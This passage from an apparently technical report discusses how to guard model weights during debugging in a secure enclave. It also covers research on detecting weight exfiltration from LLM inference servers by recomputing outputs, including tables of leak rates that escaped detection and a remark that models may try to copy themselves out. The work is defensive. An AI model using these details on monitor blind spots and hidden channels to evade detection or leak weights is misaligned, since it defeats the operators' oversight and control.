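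Neither method prevents someone from combining the results of separate jobs, for example by subtracting one output from another. The accelerator receives two approved sequences, so the operator needs records that cover both jobs to notice the connection. If nobody notices, the shared budget still limits how much information can leak.

### Comparing the remedies

Operators can reduce debug output in several ways, and each makes some bugs harder to find. The table shows five of them applied to the overflow in layer 31, where a product exceeds float16's limit.

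| Remedy | What leaves the enclave | Main cost to debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary functions | The largest value after each of 1,200 operations, 2.4 kB | No measurements that nobody planned for |
| Coarse rounding | A four-bit dump of the up-projection's inputs and outputs, 9.2 GB | Small errors disappear |
| Comparison inside the enclave | The number of the first layer that differs, one byte | The researcher needs a trusted second version |
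| Dump readable only inside | Whatever the researcher remembers | Slow access with limited tools |
| Approval for exceptions | A dump for 100 tokens, 7.4 MB | Delay, and scarce reviewers |

Fixed summary functions are the best default. The enclave's own software would calculate them over whole tensors, as with Apple's approved log fields, so the researcher couldn't replace a norm with something else. The summaries would reveal most overflows, disconnected layers and sudden jumps in gradients. Like Apple's fields, they would miss errors that only an unplanned measurement, such as a token count, would reveal. They also need to count against the budget, because a hostile author can still influence the values they summarise.

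Coarse rounding is the weakest remedy. It makes the dump four times smaller, but sending it would still take 24 days under the one-year cap, and recovery from dumps can still work despite some rounding if there is enough data. Rounding can also destroy the information the researcher needs. Four bits allow 16 levels, which are 40 apart if they are evenly spaced from −300 to 300 to include the extreme activations. Every value between 0 and 40 then becomes 20. The researcher could still see values approaching overflow but would miss a wrong scaling factor that turned a 1 into a 2.

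Comparing two programs inside the enclave releases the least data. For the overflow, the researcher could compare the float16 program with a bfloat16 version known to work. If the comparison also measures normal rounding differences, it needs about three times as much computation as a single run. The comparison can't find a mistake that both versions share, and new research code often has no trusted version to compare against.

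Keeping a dump inside preserves all the detail, but the full dump for this bug contains 18 billion numbers, so a researcher would need software to search it. Because the draft bans interactive coding, the software must be either a signed tool with fixed functions or another compiled graph.

The draft's physical rules would suit a reading room but make it expensive to run. They forbid cameras and wireless devices in the secure areas that house the network, and they require two authorised people to be present at all times. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort, so an ordinary researcher might need one for a whole afternoon of debugging.

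An AI agent could read the dump inside the enclave and send back a short diagnosis. The diagnosis would still count against the budget, and the operator would have to trust the agent. The draft describes models that try to copy themselves out as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to them.

Some bugs will need an exception. The draft recommends that two people authorise sensitive operations. When weights are involved, at least one must be a custodian with the highest vetting level. An operator could apply this rule to raw dumps. The approvers would have to examine the graph as well as the output, because people can't recognise weights by looking at the numbers. Even after approval, sending just the 100-token dump would take more than six hours under the cap of 320 bytes per second.

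### Checking a model's answers by recomputing them

Another defence is to check whether an output matches what the approved program should have produced. Researchers have developed this idea for servers that run language models for customers. An attacker who controls such a server can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate, trusted server, the verifier, that recomputes a random sample of answers. It uses the same model, prompt and random seed (the starting number that determines the random choices during text generation). If the original server is honest, its tokens should match the verifier's almost exactly. An attacker can't communicate anything at a position where the verifier would accept only one token, and can communicate at most one bit where it would accept two.

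The check can't remove the channel completely, because rounding differences between honest runs occasionally change which token is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues approximate this by assuming that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens. An attacker could then send an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 bits if they could choose freely among 128,000 tokens.

The tests covered four models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

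Checking answers takes less computing time than generating them, since the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The verifier can also check only a random sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The attacker must not be able to predict the sample, change the logs or control the random seeds.

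False alarms are a practical problem. The paper reports a rate below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of results. Even at 0.01%, 70,000 honest tokens would produce about seven alarms. The operator has to decide how many suspicious tokens justify an investigation.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Across 250 honest answers, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of trials on every model. It also missed the weaker of the two simulated attackers every time.

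Their alternative combines weak evidence from many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding. During monitoring, the evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

E = 1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls the size of the change. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and one without halves it. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as hard to explain, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues, provided that the prompts and software stay similar to those used for the initial measurements.

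Against the weaker attacker, who didn't know the random seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every trial on all four models, after a median of between 6 and 14 answers. It raised no false alarms. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch.

| Model | Slowest leak tested, bits per token | Trials with an alarm | Fastest leak tested, bits per token | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
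| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 | 0% | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 | 0% | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 | 0% | 0.0304 | 0% |

The two models with poor results are both mixture-of-experts models. They produced more mismatches than the other two even without an attack, which made an attack harder to detect, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

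The remaining capacity is small compared with the size of a whole model. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 37 trillion tokens to steal the 140 GB example model, or about 2.7 trillion if they compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight. Stealing a 256-byte key would take only about 68,000 tokens.

### Could the same checks work for debug tensors?

A text answer is a sequence of tokens chosen from a fixed vocabulary, and most small rounding differences don't change which tokens are chosen. The same differences do change the numbers in a debug tensor that leaves the enclave, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

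Suppose recomputation can't determine the last bit of each two-byte number. The activation dump for one layer and 500,000 tokens contains 4.1 billion numbers, so the uncertain bits could carry 512 MB. That is 6.25% of the dump, over 12 times the share that Rinberg and colleagues left open for text. The uncertain bits in twenty such dumps could carry the 10.1 GB compressed copy of the 70B model. Near-exact recomputation therefore protects much less against leaks through large tensors than through text, although it would be adequate for a few summary statistics.

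Exact recomputation would close this gap, but it is rare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs. A common cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order of additions. Special kernels can make the results independent of the batch, and a verifier with the same hardware and software can then check for exact equality.

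This is easier to do in an enclave than on a public service, because the compiled graph already fixes the operations and the operator controls the hardware and the batch. The operator would still need to ensure that sums across accelerators always happen in the same order. For a long training job, the verifier could recompute randomly chosen steps, but only if the enclave had saved the model's state before each one.

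Karvonen and colleagues also developed a check on activations that tolerates rounding differences. It multiplies the activations by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint and compares it with one from a trusted run. With only two tokens, the check could almost perfectly distinguish a normal model from one with weights rounded to four bits. This could help an operator find a faulty accelerator or a wrong setting. But because the check tolerates rounding differences, it can't rule out data hidden in differences of that size.

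If the trusted server has to recompute an entire dump, the simplest solution is to release the trusted server's copy and discard the original. An attacker on the main server then cannot influence the released numbers. This doubles the computation for the job, but nobody has to decide how much the two copies may differ.

Recomputation protects against a compromised host, including one that carries out a composition attack, because the host's output won't match the approved graph's. It doesn't protect against a hostile graph that has passed review. If the approved graph returns a slice of weights, the trusted server will return the same slice, and the outputs will match. Rinberg and colleagues exclude the similar case of a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour.
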